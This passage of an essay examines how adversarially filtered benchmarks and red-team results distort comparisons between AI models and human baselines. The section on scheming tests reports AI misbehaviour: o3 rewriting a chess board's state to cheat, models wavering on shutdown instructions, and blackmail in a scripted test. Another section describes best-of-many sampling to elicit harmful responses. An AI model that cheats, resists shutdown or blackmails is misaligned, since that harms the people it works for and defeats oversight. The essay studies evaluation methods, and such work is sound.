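Neil Dorans of ETS objected that Freedle had miscalculated the size of the effect. For each item, Freedle divided correct answers by the number of students who had attempted it, leaving out those who had skipped it. Dorans (2010), in *Unfair Treatment vs. Confirmation Bias?*, illustrates the problem with two equally able groups and two items. Both groups get 80% on the early item and 40% on the late one, for an average of 60%. But half of the second group never reaches the late item. Leaving those students out doubles the group's score on that item to 80% and raises its average to 80%, although neither item has DIF. Dorans says that Freedle's large effects mostly disappear when all students are counted.

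Dorans also opposed the R-score itself, because a hard test does a poor job of telling weaker students apart. For Black students, the harder half of one test had a reliability of 0.83, compared with 0.89 for the easier half. In *Examining Freedle's Claims About Bias and His Proposed Solution*, Dorans and Zeller (2004) add that their DIF results differed from Freedle's, which came from old editions of the SAT. Freedle defended his work in *The Truth and the Truthful Sages That Spin It* (2004).

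In 2010, Santelices and Wilson repeated Freedle's analysis in *Unfair Treatment?*, using 1994 and 1999 SAT data from California students whose best language was English. They again found that the harder an item was, the more it tended to favor Black students. They concluded, as quoted by Inside Higher Ed, that the criticisms did not "invalidate Freedle's claims that the SAT treats African American minorities unfairly". The College Board, which owns the SAT, replied that the sample was narrow and the results inconsistent.

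The correlation between DIF and the share of students who answered an item correctly was −0.41 in one sample and −0.14 in another, even though, as Dorans points out, both samples had answered the same items from the 1999 edition. Dorans analyzed that edition with nationwide data from 227,931 white and 28,753 Black students, and emphasizes a correlation of −0.18, which is based on difficulty for Black students alone. When difficulty is measured across all students, as Santelices and Wilson measured it, the same data give −0.29. The pattern on this edition was therefore real, and Dorans accepts that such correlations exist.

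The effect seems small. If DIF changed steadily with difficulty, Dorans's figures imply that Black students would score about 0.7 percentage points higher on the harder half than white students with the same total score, or about a quarter of one item out of 39. The raw gap on the whole test was about 13 points. The effect may have been larger on the older editions that Freedle studied, because ETS began screening SAT items for DIF only in the late 1980s.

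The pattern also does not show that the SAT is unfair overall. Analysts had matched students by total score, so the differences averaged out to about zero across the test. The differences show that easy items favored white students relative to hard items, but the fair standard could be the hard items, the easy ones or something in between. Dorans argues that a better way to check how colleges use the scores is to test whether the scores predict college grades equally well for each group. SAT scores tend to predict higher college grades than Black students go on to earn, which counts against Freedle's view, although the grades may themselves be biased.

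### Where the likeness to AI tests ends

In all three cases, the size of the raw gap depended partly on the choice of items. Hackett, Holland and colleagues (1987) tested this directly in *Test Construction Manipulating Score Differences Between Black and White Examinees*. They built some forms to maximize the gap and others to minimize it, then gave these and ordinary forms to random samples of test-takers. They found that they could change the gap while keeping the content and average difficulty the same. Tesh adds that the reduced-gap forms were less reliable and that only 64 Black test-takers took them.

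The Stanford-Binet and Golden Rule procedures were meant to narrow the gap between groups of people, whereas filtering items against a model widens the gap between people and models. A test builder could apply the Golden Rule procedure to AI by keeping the items on which people and models score most alike. Few readers would accept the resulting small gap as proof that models had caught up with people, and a large gap on items chosen because a model failed them needs the same caution.

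Chance also plays a larger part in many AI tests. ETS chose items using the answers of whole groups of candidates. Even with 100 Black candidates, an item's correct-answer rate has a standard error of about five points, so some items that looked equally easy for both groups would show a wider gap the next time. A builder who runs one model once has only one right or wrong answer per item, so regression to the mean can be much stronger.

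The groups in these disputes were also far more alike than people and language models are, since they were all human and took the same test under similar conditions. On six SAT editions from 1999, ETS's screening procedure put 452 of 468 verbal items in its lowest category of DIF between Black and white students. In Dhar and colleagues' study of language models, merely translating a test produced DIF on about a third to a half of the items tested. It is therefore much safer to assume that most items work the same way for both groups on the SAT than in a comparison between people and models.

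## Tests of safe behaviour, where the worst case matters

Most of the tests discussed so far measure what a system can do, such as answer a chemistry question. Many safety tests measure what it tends to do, such as whether it lies, flatters its user or helps with a harmful request. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, call the first capability and the second propensity. A system might try to prevent its own shutdown without knowing how, or know how but do it only when told to.

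Some tests measure both what a system can do and what it tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) gives the example of TimeQA and MentalQA, where half the questions have no answer in the passage provided. A system that reads well but always offers an answer will do badly on them.

In item response theory, more ability always helps, but a system can have too much or too little of a tendency. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, illustrate this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 gamble is worth the most on average, but a very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500. They therefore give each item a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and multiply two of the usual curves:

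P = A / [(1 + e^(−a(θ − l))) × (1 + e^(−a(u − θ)))]

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, a sets how steep the curve is, and A scales the formula so that P is 1 midway between the limits.

Suppose θ measures how readily a system complies with requests, and an item's limits are −1 and 1. With a = 2.72, a system at 0 always responds well. A system at 2, which complies too readily, and one at −2, which refuses too readily, each succeed about 7% of the time. If a person is at −2 and a model is at 2, the raw gap between their scores is zero even though they have opposite faults. A group of people split evenly between −2 and 2 would average 0, the ideal tendency, but still score about 7%.

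### Three claims about failures

A test of safe behavior can support three kinds of claim:

- **Existence:** the model has responded badly to at least one input.
- **Rate:** the model responds badly to a certain share of a stated range of inputs.
- **Comparison:** the model responds badly more often than people do, on the same inputs and under the same conditions.

Adversarial selection works well for showing that a system can fail, because one genuine failure is enough, however long it took to find. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, often serves as such an "existence proof". Red teaming can also uncover problems that nobody had thought to look for.

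Choosing test items that defeat models distorts the failure rate. A model that responds badly to only 20 of 10,000 typical requests will fail half of a 40-item test that includes all 20.

The scoring rule can distort a rate just as much. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two ways of getting harmful responses from the same model. The two rates measure different things. For the 89%, the researchers generated 392 responses to each request and judged the one that looked most harmful, while for the 31% they judged a single response. A request with a 1% chance of producing a harmful response on each try has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 tries.

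Adversarial selection doesn't show whether a model fails more often than people, because a search for the model's failures gives no information about how often people fail. In the example above, people might have responded badly to two of the 10,000 requests or to 200. Testing people on only the 40 selected items wouldn't answer the question either, since the builder chose those items because the model failed on them.

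A comparison also needs marking with the same error rates on both sides. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each respond harmfully half the time and an automated judge marks 80% of each system's responses correctly. For one system, the judge catches 90% of the harmful responses but wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, so it reports a harmful response rate of 60%. For the other, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so it reports 46%. The same could happen if a judge set up to mark models' answers is used on people's answers.

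### Attackers choose their inputs too

A serious objection to asking for representative items in safety tests is that people who want harmful help look for a request that works, rather than sending a random sample. A model might respond badly to only 0.01% of everyday requests and still have a weakness that someone can exploit every time.

Once one person finds a way to make a model behave unsafely, others can reuse it, often against every copy of the model. So a low average failure rate is little protection, and a developer looking for weaknesses will learn more from a determined search than from a random sample of conversations.

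The objection justifies searching for a model's failures and measuring how often attackers with given skills and resources succeed. It doesn't show that models are less safe than people, because people face attackers too. Fraudsters, for example, choose their victims and stories carefully. If the worst case is what matters, we should compare the model's worst case with the human's, which requires searching just as hard for human failures.

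### The arithmetic of unequal search

If a test-taker fails with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table compares a model that fails 0.1% of the time with a person who fails 1% of the time.

| Number of tries | Chance that the model fails at least once | Chance that the person fails at least once |
|---|---|---|
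| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | over 99.9% |

The person is ten times as likely to fail on any one try. But if researchers try the model 1,000 times and the person once, they have a 63% chance of seeing the model fail and the person succeed. Testing a few more people doesn't help much. If 30 people get one try each and none fails, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%.

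The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of failure. Suppose one model has a 20% chance of responding badly to any request, while another always responds badly to a fifth of requests and never to the rest. With one try per request, both fail 20% of the time. With 49 tries per request, the first model fails at least once on nearly all requests, while the second still fails on 20%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this with Llama 2 models. Under most settings, about 20% of single responses were harmful, but the share of requests with at least one harmful response in 49 tries varied widely.

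It is also hard to search for failures as thoroughly in people as in models. Researchers can reset a model after each try, while a person remembers the last attempt and may become suspicious. Researchers could instead measure how much effort it takes to produce a first failure in people and in models.

### How often people fall for phishing

Phishing emails, which try to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password, are a human counterpart to these tests. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analyzed eight months of simulated phishing at UCSD Health, a large healthcare organization in California. Its security staff sent 19,789 employees about one fake email a month, and an employee failed by clicking the link.

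In the first month, 9.7% of employees failed. After eight months, 56% had failed at least once, 25.9% at least twice and 3.5% at least four times. One employee failed every time. A researcher would call about 90% of these people safe after one test, but fewer than half after eight.

Employees received about 7.5 emails each and failed about 12.7% of them on average. If everyone had been equally likely to click every time, about 64% would have failed at least once. The real figure was lower because some people clicked repeatedly while others rarely did.

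The choice of email mattered even more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, compared with 30.8% for one about vacation policy. If a test builder had kept only the two most successful emails, the human failure rate would have been about 30% instead of 12.7%. When people select test items that defeat a model, they raise its measured failure rate in the same way.

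An attacker may need only one success. If 100 employees each have a 1.8% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one of them does is about 84%, so even the least effective email would probably work on someone in a large department.

Rates also differ between workplaces. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) reports that 32.1% of 14,733 employees clicked on at least one link or attachment when sent up to eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months. Differences in the emails could explain much of the gap with UCSD Health.

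Neither study compares people with AI models, and clicking on a link is less serious than handing over patient records. UCSD Health also set up its email system to let the fake messages through, so employees faced them without the usual filters, which is like testing a model without its developer's safeguards. But the searches were also mild. The security staff sent the same few emails to thousands of people without tailoring them, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

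### Images that mislead hurried people

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether people make mistakes on images altered to fool AI models. They used ten image-recognition models to design small changes to photographs, for example to make the models classify a cat as a dog. Then they showed 38 people each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns, and asked them to choose between two answers, such as cat and dog.

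Blurring or cluttering a photograph can also cause mistakes, so the experiment had two controls. In one, people saw a photograph with the same alteration applied upside down. In the other, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for an airplane, and the researchers checked whether the alteration influenced the choice.

It did in all three groups of images: pets, vegetables, and spiders and snakes. People also made more mistakes on the altered images than on the originals. In the pets group, 29 of 35 people did so, and 22 of 35 did worse on the altered images than on those with the upside-down alteration.

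The effect was much larger for the models. Inception V4, one of the ten models used to design the changes, got none of the altered images right, but it got 86% to 96% right when the changes were applied upside down. The changes also fooled two models that were not used to design them, 57% to 89% of the time depending on the images and the condition. People with unlimited time generally recognized the altered images correctly.

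Elsayed and colleagues allow that people may be far more robust than models, but they also raise the possibility that people with unlimited time are just as vulnerable to images that nobody has found yet. The researchers designed their changes to the images to defeat models, and they had no comparable way to search for images that defeat people. The experiment is good evidence that hurried people share some of the models' weaknesses, but it can't show how people would do if someone searched for images that defeat them.

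### The ETHICS Hard Test

Hendrycks and colleagues used small versions of BERT and RoBERTa to choose items for the ordinary test and the Hard Test in their moral-judgment dataset, ETHICS. The method had four steps:

1. Train both models on 80% of the candidate items and test them on the other 20%.
2. Do this five times with different splits, so that every item gets a score for how badly the models did on it.
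3. Put the items with the worst average scores in the Hard Test.
4. Take a sample of the remaining items, check again that annotators agree on them, and use these as the ordinary test.

The hardest items had already gone into the Hard Test, so the ordinary test is not a random sample of the pool. Comparing the two tests therefore exaggerates how much harder the filtered items are than typical ones.

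| Test-taker | Ordinary test | Hard Test | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 24.2% | 24.2% | 0 |
| BERT-base | 51.6% | 24.0% | 27.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 68.0% | 44.1% | 23.9 |
| GPT-3 | 39.3% | 32.3% | 7.0 |

BERT-base scored 12 points higher than GPT-3 on the ordinary test but 8 points lower on the Hard Test. The filter's adversaries were closely related to BERT and RoBERTa and had learned from the same kind of training items, whereas GPT-3 was given only a few examples in its prompt. GPT-3's lower starting score also left less room for it to fall, but that can't explain why it overtook BERT-base.

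A low score on the Hard Test isn't a measure of poor moral reasoning, because some items may have defeated the two small models through unusual wording or a doubtful label. *Ethic-BERT* (2025) nevertheless describes the test as making models rely on deeper moral reasoning instead of statistical shortcuts.

The 93.9% that annotators in India scored can't serve as a baseline for the Hard Test. It comes from short scenarios in the ordinary test, and it measures the majority vote of ten people, not a typical person's answers. The dataset also leaves out most scenarios on which people disagree. For three of its five subjects, Hendrycks and colleagues kept an item only if at least four of five annotators gave the same answer, which raises any human score.

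Even a perfect score would show only that a model can recognize wrong behaviour, not that it would avoid it. One scenario describes a customer who gets too much change and knowingly leaves with it. A person can recognize that this is wrong and still keep the money, just as a model can label a lie as wrong and still lie.

### Missing controls in tests for scheming

Researchers who test behaviour directly have to decide what counts as evidence. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reviewed tests for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers were excited when the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", but they hadn't worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later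 recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in many scheming studies. Some rely on a few striking examples, and others treat any departure from perfect behavior as evidence of scheming, although models also make ordinary mistakes. In one chess study, the model o3 tried to rewrite the state of the board in 74% of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept this as evidence that it often cheats. But the study's definition of hacking also included unexpected moves, which could just be poor play.

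They suggest controls that keep the structure of a test but remove the menacing story. A model given two conflicting instructions, one of them to shut down, may waver. Researchers could check whether it wavers just as much when told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better. If so, its wavering in the shutdown test is weak evidence of a drive to avoid shutdown.

People could also be a useful control. In a test that ended in blackmail, the script ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model. To find out whether models blackmail more readily than people, researchers would have to give people the same role and script. Many people who would never consider blackmail at work might choose it in a role-play. Summerfield and colleagues similarly argue that actors' willingness to betray friends on stage is a poor guide to how they behave in real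 life.

One reply to this criticism is that a single example is enough when the worst case could be catastrophic. Summerfield and colleagues agree that examples can reveal possible dangers, but argue that researchers need to know whether the behaviour recurs. A tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may be cheating or mistaken, and only a pattern of calls can show which.

A developer can reasonably take precautions after one well-documented failure, before anyone knows how common it is. But however harmful a mistake would be, one example can't support a claim about how often models scheme or whether people would do the same.

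### Whether safety items measure what they name

Even with a fair search and good controls, it can still be unclear what the items measure. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, gave 53 models 56 tests of capability and safety. They reasoned that tests of the same thing should rank models in much the same order, and the capability tests largely did. But tests of refusal, bias or the ability to detect unsafe content often agreed only weakly with other tests of the same kind, and some pairs ranked the models in roughly opposite orders.

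Scores on ethics tests closely followed general capability. Desai and colleagues used the one-parameter formula to predict models' answers on pairs of tests, first with one ability for both tests and then with a separate ability for each. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, using separate abilities improved predictions by 0.012 on average for an ethics test paired with a capability test, the same as for two capability tests. The improvement was 0.062 when a test of whether models refuse harmful requests was paired with a test of whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. Models that did well on one of these tended to do badly on the other, so a good score on either alone is weak evidence of good judgment.

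BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, can also measure how carefully someone reads. One item reads: "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reads carelessly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, by 0.15 on average. If people beat a model on BBQ, they may be less biased or may just have read more carefully.

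Weak agreement doesn't prove the tests are bad. Desai and colleagues point out that safety may have many separate parts, and a model can be fair about gender but not about race. Format also matters, since tests marked by an AI judge tended to resemble each other whatever they were meant to measure. A single human baseline for "bias" or "safety" still makes little sense if the tests under that name measure different things.

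Asking models about their own behavior doesn't solve the problem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* compares models' answers to a 300-item questionnaire with 151 people's ratings of how the models responded to ordinary requests. The average correlation across five traits was 0.09. For caution, it was −0.14, which is not reliably different from zero. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it as slightly more guarded. The partial exception was wordiness, with a correlation of 0.40 but a wide margin of error.

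These estimates are rough because they cover only 25 models, but they rule out a strong average link between models' self-reports and their behaviour. A study that gave people and models the same honesty questionnaire would therefore compare self-descriptions, and would be poor evidence about which group lies more.

### When the standard is a norm

Human scores also mean something different when the right response depends on a norm rather than on what people usually do. On TruthfulQA, for example, a false answer counts as wrong even if most people believe it. A model that clicked on 10% of UCSD Health's phishing emails would do better than the average employee, but a hospital could still reasonably refuse to let it access patient records.

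A human baseline can help check the norm itself. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities that another study had treated as harmful. Complying would clearly have broken OpenAI's rules in only one case. Seven requests were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Sensible people would probably help with some of these requests, and the original study's marking would count that as a failure. A low human score on such items would be a reason to recheck the marking before drawing conclusions about people or models.

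A baseline can also show whether anyone meets the standard. If trained pharmacists almost never give out dangerous information, that suggests a near-zero failure rate is possible without refusing every question about medicines. The general public would be the wrong comparison, because pharmacists have professional duties that most people don't.

How people typically behave matters most when a model would replace them in a particular job. If a bank's staff approve 2% of fraudulent payments and a model would approve 1%, the model would reduce losses, provided both rates cover the same payments and fraudsters don't learn to exploit the model more easily than they exploit the staff. The bank would still have to decide separately how many fraudulent payments it should tolerate.

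## Designs that support a fair comparison

Test builders can use hard items and still compare models fairly with people, but they have to plan the comparison before they filter the items. Each design below corrects only one distortion, so a careful study would combine several.

### A random sample beside the selected items

A builder can draw a random sample from the candidate pool before filtering, give it to people and models along with the selected items, and report the gap between people and models on each set. The difference between the two gaps shows how much the filter added to the gap on the selected items. In the earlier example of 100 items, where a person and a model were equally good overall, the gap on a fresh run would be about 20 points on the selected items and about zero on the random sample.

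Filtering can have a very large effect on scores. For most of the models that Phang and colleagues used as adversaries, the filter's first pass alone removed more than half of the test items. A reader who saw only the filtered scores would badly misjudge the models.

The items left over after filtering can't serve as the random sample, because the hardest ones have been removed. A random sample is also expensive, because people have to answer many items that both they and the model find easy. If people and the model each answer about 90% of the pool correctly and their errors are unrelated, the measured gap between their accuracies has a margin of error of about 8 points with 100 random items and about 4 points with 400.

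A random sample represents only the pool it came from. A random sample of TruthfulQA's questions would still be slanted against models. To support a claim about the questions patients ask, the sample has to come from a pool of patients' questions.

### Weighting solved items back in

A builder who can't afford a separate sample can keep a known fraction of the items the adversary model solved, and count each one more heavily. The weight is 1 divided by the item's chance of being in the test:

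weighted score = (sum of the weights of correctly answered items) / (sum of all weights)

In the 100-item example, the builder keeps all 50 items the model failed, at weight 1, and a random 5 of the 50 it solved, at weight 10. On a fresh run, the model gets about 30% of the first group right and 70% of the second. Its plain average on the 55 items is about 33%. Its weighted score is (15 + 35) / 100, or 50%, which is its true average on the full pool.

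If the builder keeps none of the items the adversary solved, no weighting can recover the 50% score. The builder may still know the adversary's score on the full pool, because the filter recorded that the adversary solved 50 of the 100 items. But people and other models never saw the discarded items, so their scores on the full pool are unknown.

Weighting makes the score less precise. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that such weights remove the bias from a selected sample but add a new source of variance. In the example, five items carry half the total weight, and the person's weighted score is only about as precise as a plain score on 18 items. Keeping half of the solved items at weight 2 would make the test 75 items long and about as precise as a plain score on 67 items. A random draw of 55 items would also measure the pool more precisely than the weighted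 55, so weighting makes sense mainly for builders who also want to study a model's failures.

Choosing test items strategically can sometimes make estimates more precise. *Active Testing* (2021) describes how to choose which items to label when labels are expensive. Choosing the items a model is least certain about would overstate its error, since they tend to be harder than average, but weighting the results corrects this and gives a much more precise estimate than a random sample of the same size. The estimate for people may not become more precise, though, because items that are informative about a model's error may tell us little about human error.

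Weighting also fails wherever an item had no chance of being kept. Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only within a range of difficulty where a test has no items, the test can miss the improvement completely, however many times researchers rerun it. They propose rewriting existing items to fall into the empty ranges. Adding three such items to a benchmark reduced the combined width of its three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. But they measured difficulty on models, so the new items may not fill the same gaps for people.

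### Fresh answers for the final score

The easiest improvement is to select items using one set of answers and compute scores from another. In the 100-item example, this raises the model's score from 0% to about 30%. The same rule applies to the human answers used to check whether items are solvable. In the example with one human tester, following it would lower the human baseline from 100% to 67%. With 30 recruits, a test builder could have ten check the items and use only the other twenty for the baseline.

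Rerunning a model costs little if it is still available, but the version of GPT-3 used to filter TruthfulQA no longer is. If a model always gives its most probable answer, a rerun is uninformative because the model will repeat the same mistakes, so the test's builder has to change the items slightly, for example by rewording them.

Altered items need a new human baseline too, because a change that looks harmless can affect people and models differently. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell gives an example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. An earlier study had found that GPT-3 matched or beat people on puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Mitchell and Martha Lewis rewrote the puzzles with a shuffled alphabet or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did much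 worse.

Fresh answers remove only the effect of luck, so the model in the 100-item example still trails the person by 20 points.

### An unrelated adversary model

Using a different model as the adversary reduces this remaining penalty, if the two models have different weaknesses. Suppose two test-takers each answer a share m of the pool correctly, and their errors have a correlation of r. Then either one's expected score on the items the other failed is

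score on the filtered items = m × (1 − r)

If two test-takers each answer 90% of the pool correctly, how well each scores on the items the other failed depends on r, the correlation between their errors. Each scores 90% on those items when r is 0, 72% when r is 0.2, and 40% when r is 0.56.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each agreed with the answer key on 91% to 93% of pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Among six leading models, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as between versions of Gemini (0.40).

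*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher average correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It cites earlier research in which human forecasters' errors correlated at 0.1 to 0.3, although those people answered different questions from the models.

Models may share weaknesses because they learn from much of the same text and go through similar training afterwards. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, and in a larger set of 349 models, so did those with the same architecture or a similar size. More accurate models agreed more even after the researchers allowed for these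 factors. A model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, with no publicly stated connection between them.

Kim and colleagues measured whether models make the same mistake, but a filter depends on whether they fail the same items. Hossain and colleagues' correlations are therefore more relevant, though they come from a judging task with only a few hundred pairs. Hossain and colleagues couldn't identify why the models' errors were correlated. Training three small models further on people's preferences made their errors slightly less correlated, so this kind of training alone probably doesn't explain the correlation.

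A company name is therefore a poor guide to whether an adversary model is unrelated to the model being tested, and builders should measure the correlation between the two on a sample of items. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones. But a small model with such a low correlation makes a weak filter. If the correlation were zero, the filtered test would be no harder for the leading model than the original pool.

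A filter is fair only if the adversary's errors correlate equally with people's errors and the tested model's. Suppose people and a new model each answer 90% of the pool correctly, and the adversary's errors correlate at 0.2 with people's and at 0.42 with the new model's. People will score 72% on the filtered test and the model 52%, even though they are equally accurate on the full pool. Any AI adversary whose errors resemble other models' errors more than people's will have this effect, even if it is not among the models tested.

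### A matching set selected against people

Test builders can select items symmetrically. They collect one set that a model failed and another that people failed, then give both sets to new people and to fresh runs of the model.

In the 100-item example, the person had a 50% chance on every item, so the items the person failed would be a random half of the pool. On a new attempt at those items, the person and the model would each score about 50%. The person would lead by 20 points on the set selected against the model and by zero on the set selected against the person. If the person's chances varied across items as much as the model's, but the two had unrelated weak spots, the person would lead by 20 points on the first set and trail by 20 on the second.

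The average of the two gaps is zero, the correct answer, in the second case but 10 points in the first. It is reliable only when both sides are equally uneven, so reporting the gaps separately is safer.

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes an image recognition experiment in which Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs until people could barely recognize them. People could identify an airplane from a small patch showing its cockpit and a wheel, but their accuracy dropped sharply when the patch was any smaller. Neural networks lost accuracy gradually on the same patches, and Ullman's team concluded that people and machines recognize objects in fundamentally different ways.

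However, the patches had been selected by testing people. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke and colleagues (2020) repeated the procedure with patches selected by testing a network, and the network's accuracy then fell just as sharply. The apparent difference in how people and machines recognize objects came largely from whether people or the network had been tested to select the patches. Firestone notes that a smaller difference remains, since people and the network needed different patches.

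Selecting items that people fail is slow. If people fail one item in ten, collecting 100 failures takes about 1,000 answers, or 33 hours at two minutes each. It takes several times longer if the builder wants items that many people fail, not just one. Items with wrong answer keys accumulate in this set, as they do in one selected against a model, and the builder can't correct the keys by majority vote because the majority may be wrong.

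### The effort needed to find a failure

Bowman and Dahl propose adversarial competitions, which suggest measuring instead how hard it is to find valid items that defeat each system. Each system faces its own search, so a model can't do better merely because its mistakes differ from those of an earlier model used to choose the items.

Bowman and Dahl were considering AI systems, but researchers could also have writers try to fool people. Suppose a team of writers makes 3,000 attempts to fool a model and 3,000 to fool people, with the same time, pay and feedback. They find 150 valid failures in the model and 60 in people, an average of one per 20 attempts for the model and one per 50 for people. The model is therefore 2.5 times as easy to fool, with a margin of error from roughly 1.9 to 3.4 if the attempts are independent.

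Existing studies usually measure how hard it is to fool models, but not how hard it is to fool people. For Adversarial NLI, Nie and colleagues timed how long item writers took to fool models, but did not ask them to fool people under the same rules. The times can therefore help compare models with each other, but not with people.

The result also depends on who searches for weaknesses. Someone who has spent years studying language models will find a model's weaknesses faster than a person's, while a con artist may be quicker with people. Software can also search a model's internal calculations for weaknesses, and no equivalent method exists for people. Even if the search is equally thorough for both, ease of fooling measures worst-case behavior, so a model could be easier to fool than people and still make fewer mistakes in ordinary use.

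### Time, tools and instructions

All of these designs assume that people and models take the test under comparable conditions. Firestone argues that this requires separating what someone or something knows (competence) from what it does on a particular test (performance). Babies drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall, but this may only reflect poor control of their hands. When psychologists show babies objects that appear to float, they stare longer, as if surprised. Firestone calls a comparison "species-fair" if it allows for such limits, and describes three ways to achieve this.

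Researchers can make the comparison fairer by giving models human limits. Some alterations that fool image models are too small to change any color value on an ordinary screen, so a person can't see them. When Elsayed and colleagues designed alterations that still fooled models after passing through a simulated human eye, people under time pressure began making some of the same mistakes.

Researchers can also give people the same limits as the machine. Image models had confidently labeled meaningless patterns as a crossword puzzle or a school bus. These labels looked absurd, but the models had to choose from a fixed list and couldn't answer "none of these". When Zhou and Firestone showed people the same patterns with a short list of labels, people picked the models' answers more often than chance.

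Sometimes the tasks have to differ. Psychologists who study rewards give children stickers and adults money, because offering both groups the same reward would be less fair. Funke and colleagues followed the same logic when they used different patches for people and machines.

Fairer conditions don't always remove a difference between humans and models. Firestone gives the example of nine neural networks that learned to judge whether one shape enclosed another, but performed near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. Neither low visual acuity nor a lack of answer options could explain this. The researchers attributed the failure to a basic limit of networks in which information flows only forward. Funke and colleagues found in their visual reasoning experiments that feedback connections were not necessarily required, which weakens that explanation.

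Firestone's advice conflicts somewhat with the more common rule of treating people and models identically. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends giving people and algorithms the same trials wherever possible and recruiting enough people who are new to the task. Which approach is better depends on the claim. A company that plans to use a model without worked examples should test it without them, even if examples would improve its score. For a claim about ability, people and models should each get whatever they need to show what they can do.

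### Practice and nested grammar

Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, shows how much a little practice can change a comparison. The model had to choose between "interrupt" and "interrupts" in sentences such as "The actors that the boy behind the daughters interrupts…". The verb should be singular to agree with "boy", but the plural nouns on either side of "boy" make this easy to get wrong.

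Earlier studies by Lakretz and colleagues found that language models did worse than people on these sentences. The people had completed 40 training trials covering every type of sentence, with feedback after each on whether they were right. The models received no examples or instructions.

Lampinen gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, a few correct sentences to read before each item. None came from the hardest type or used the test's nouns and verbs.

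| Model and examples given | Error rate on the hardest type |
|---|---|
| Chinchilla, none | 91.8% |
| Chinchilla, two | 19.2% |
| Chinchilla, eight | 15.8% |
| Smaller model (7 billion parameters), two | 24.6% |
| Smaller model, eight | 21.6% |

Guessing would give an error rate of 50%. With two examples, both models did better than people on the hardest type. When Lampinen added another level of nesting, Chinchilla's error rate rose to 38.7%, still lower than people's error rate on the easier version.

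To test whether the examples had taught the model the answer, Lampinen tried eight sentences without any nesting, and Chinchilla still did much better than people. This suggests that the examples mainly showed the model that the task called for careful grammar. People in a laboratory already know that the researcher wants correct answers, but a language model without context might imitate a hasty forum post.

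Lampinen also reanalyzed the human data. The 55 participants did not do clearly better than chance when they first saw the hardest type after training. They may have improved with further practice, but each saw that type only five times, which is too few to be sure.

The study is strong evidence that the original gap came largely from the testing procedure. It is weaker evidence that Chinchilla is better than people at this kind of grammar, because the people read Italian and looked for errors anywhere up to the end of the sentence, while the model read English and chose the next verb. Examples don't always close a gap. Lampinen cites a later study in which examples helped models reason about the properties of objects, but the benefit varied between models, and the models remained less robust than people.

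Even under equal conditions, equal scores can come from different abilities. Mitchell's group gave people and AI models simple grid puzzles and asked them to state the rule they had used. When people produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. For their other correct grids, the models stated a wrong rule or one that fit the examples by accident, and such a rule might fail on the next puzzle.

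### Standards for reporting human baselines

Readers can judge whether conditions were fair only if researchers describe them. In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew on measurement theory and research on AI evaluation to recommend how to design, run and report human baselines. They turned the recommendations into a checklist, used it to review 115 baselines, and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models reliably.

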